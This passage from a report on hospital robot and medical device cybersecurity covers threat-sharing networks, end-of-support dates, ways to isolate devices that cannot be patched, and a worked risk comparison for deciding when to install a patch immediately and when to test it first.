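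Hospitals also need to hear about problems elsewhere. Health-ISAC, which has more than 1,000 member organisations, shares signs of attack and explains what a flaw could mean for patients. Its director of medical device security, Phil Englert, says in FedTech's *FDA Tightens Its Medical Device Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) that medical devices make up only 5% to 11% of the machines on a network. Delivery robots would probably be grouped with building equipment, in a category that accounts for about 30%. A warning system that covered only medical devices would miss them. Reports should include near misses and malfunctions as well as attacks.

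Every robot should also have a published date after which the maker will stop fixing its software. In a March 2026 survey by RunSafe, which sells security software, nearly 30% of 551 people involved in buying medical devices said their organisation was using devices past this date. TechTarget's *Medical device security improves, but cyberattacks remain pervasive* also reports that 44% were using unsupported devices with known, unpatched flaws. If both figures describe the same group, the second should not be higher than the first, so neither is very reliable.

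A robot can stay in service after its support ends if the hospital can protect it in other ways. The title of an interview by Zorz (2026) suggests how: *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*. A hospital could put a delivery robot on a separate network, turn off its remote access and keep it away from patients. The assurance case would then have to show that these measures are enough. If they are not, the hospital should retire the robot.

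### When to install a patch quickly

Leaving a known flaw unpatched and installing a poorly tested patch are both risky. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and some hospitals postponed operations. A faulty update to a robot could also make it move unexpectedly.

A simple comparison can help with the decision. Let *a* be the daily chance of an attack that the patch would prevent, *d* the number of days needed for testing, and *A* the harm from such an attack. Let *q* be the chance that the untested patch causes a harm *B* that testing would have prevented. Installing the patch at once is better if

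*adA* > *qB*

Suppose testing a patch takes 14 days, the chance that the patch is harmful is 1 in 200, and a harmful patch would be as serious as an attack. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 a day, waiting carries a risk of about 0.14%, compared with 0.5% for installing the patch untested, so the hospital should test first. If someone publishes a working attack and the daily chance rises to 1 in 1,000, the risk from waiting becomes 1.4%, and the hospital should install the patch immediately. These numbers are illustrative, and a real hospital could only guess at them, but even with rough guesses it can see what would change its decision.

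The hospital may also be able to reduce the risk of an attack while it tests. Aethon did this for the TUG by changing hospitals' firewalls before all the repairs were ready. If a similar measure cut the daily chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, testing first would again be the better choice.

The public record gives some reason not to rush every patch. The FDA's cybersecurity page lists alerts dating back to 2013 about insulin pumps, pacemakers, patient monitors and other devices, and the agency knew of no patient injured or killed because of the flaws. However, hospitals may not have recognised every attack, and AI could make future attacks more common.

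Some flaws need more than a patch. About 1,200 Fresenius Kabi infusion pumps needed new hardware, and the FDA told patients to replace certain Medtronic insulin pumps. Patches for medical devices can also trigger other legal requirements, according to Morgan Lewis. Makers can release patches sooner by keeping security fixes separate from new features. A patch that only adds a missing password check needs far fewer tests than one that also changes how an arm moves. Even for a small patch, the maker should test the emergency stop before release, and the hospital should install the patch while the robot is parked and empty.
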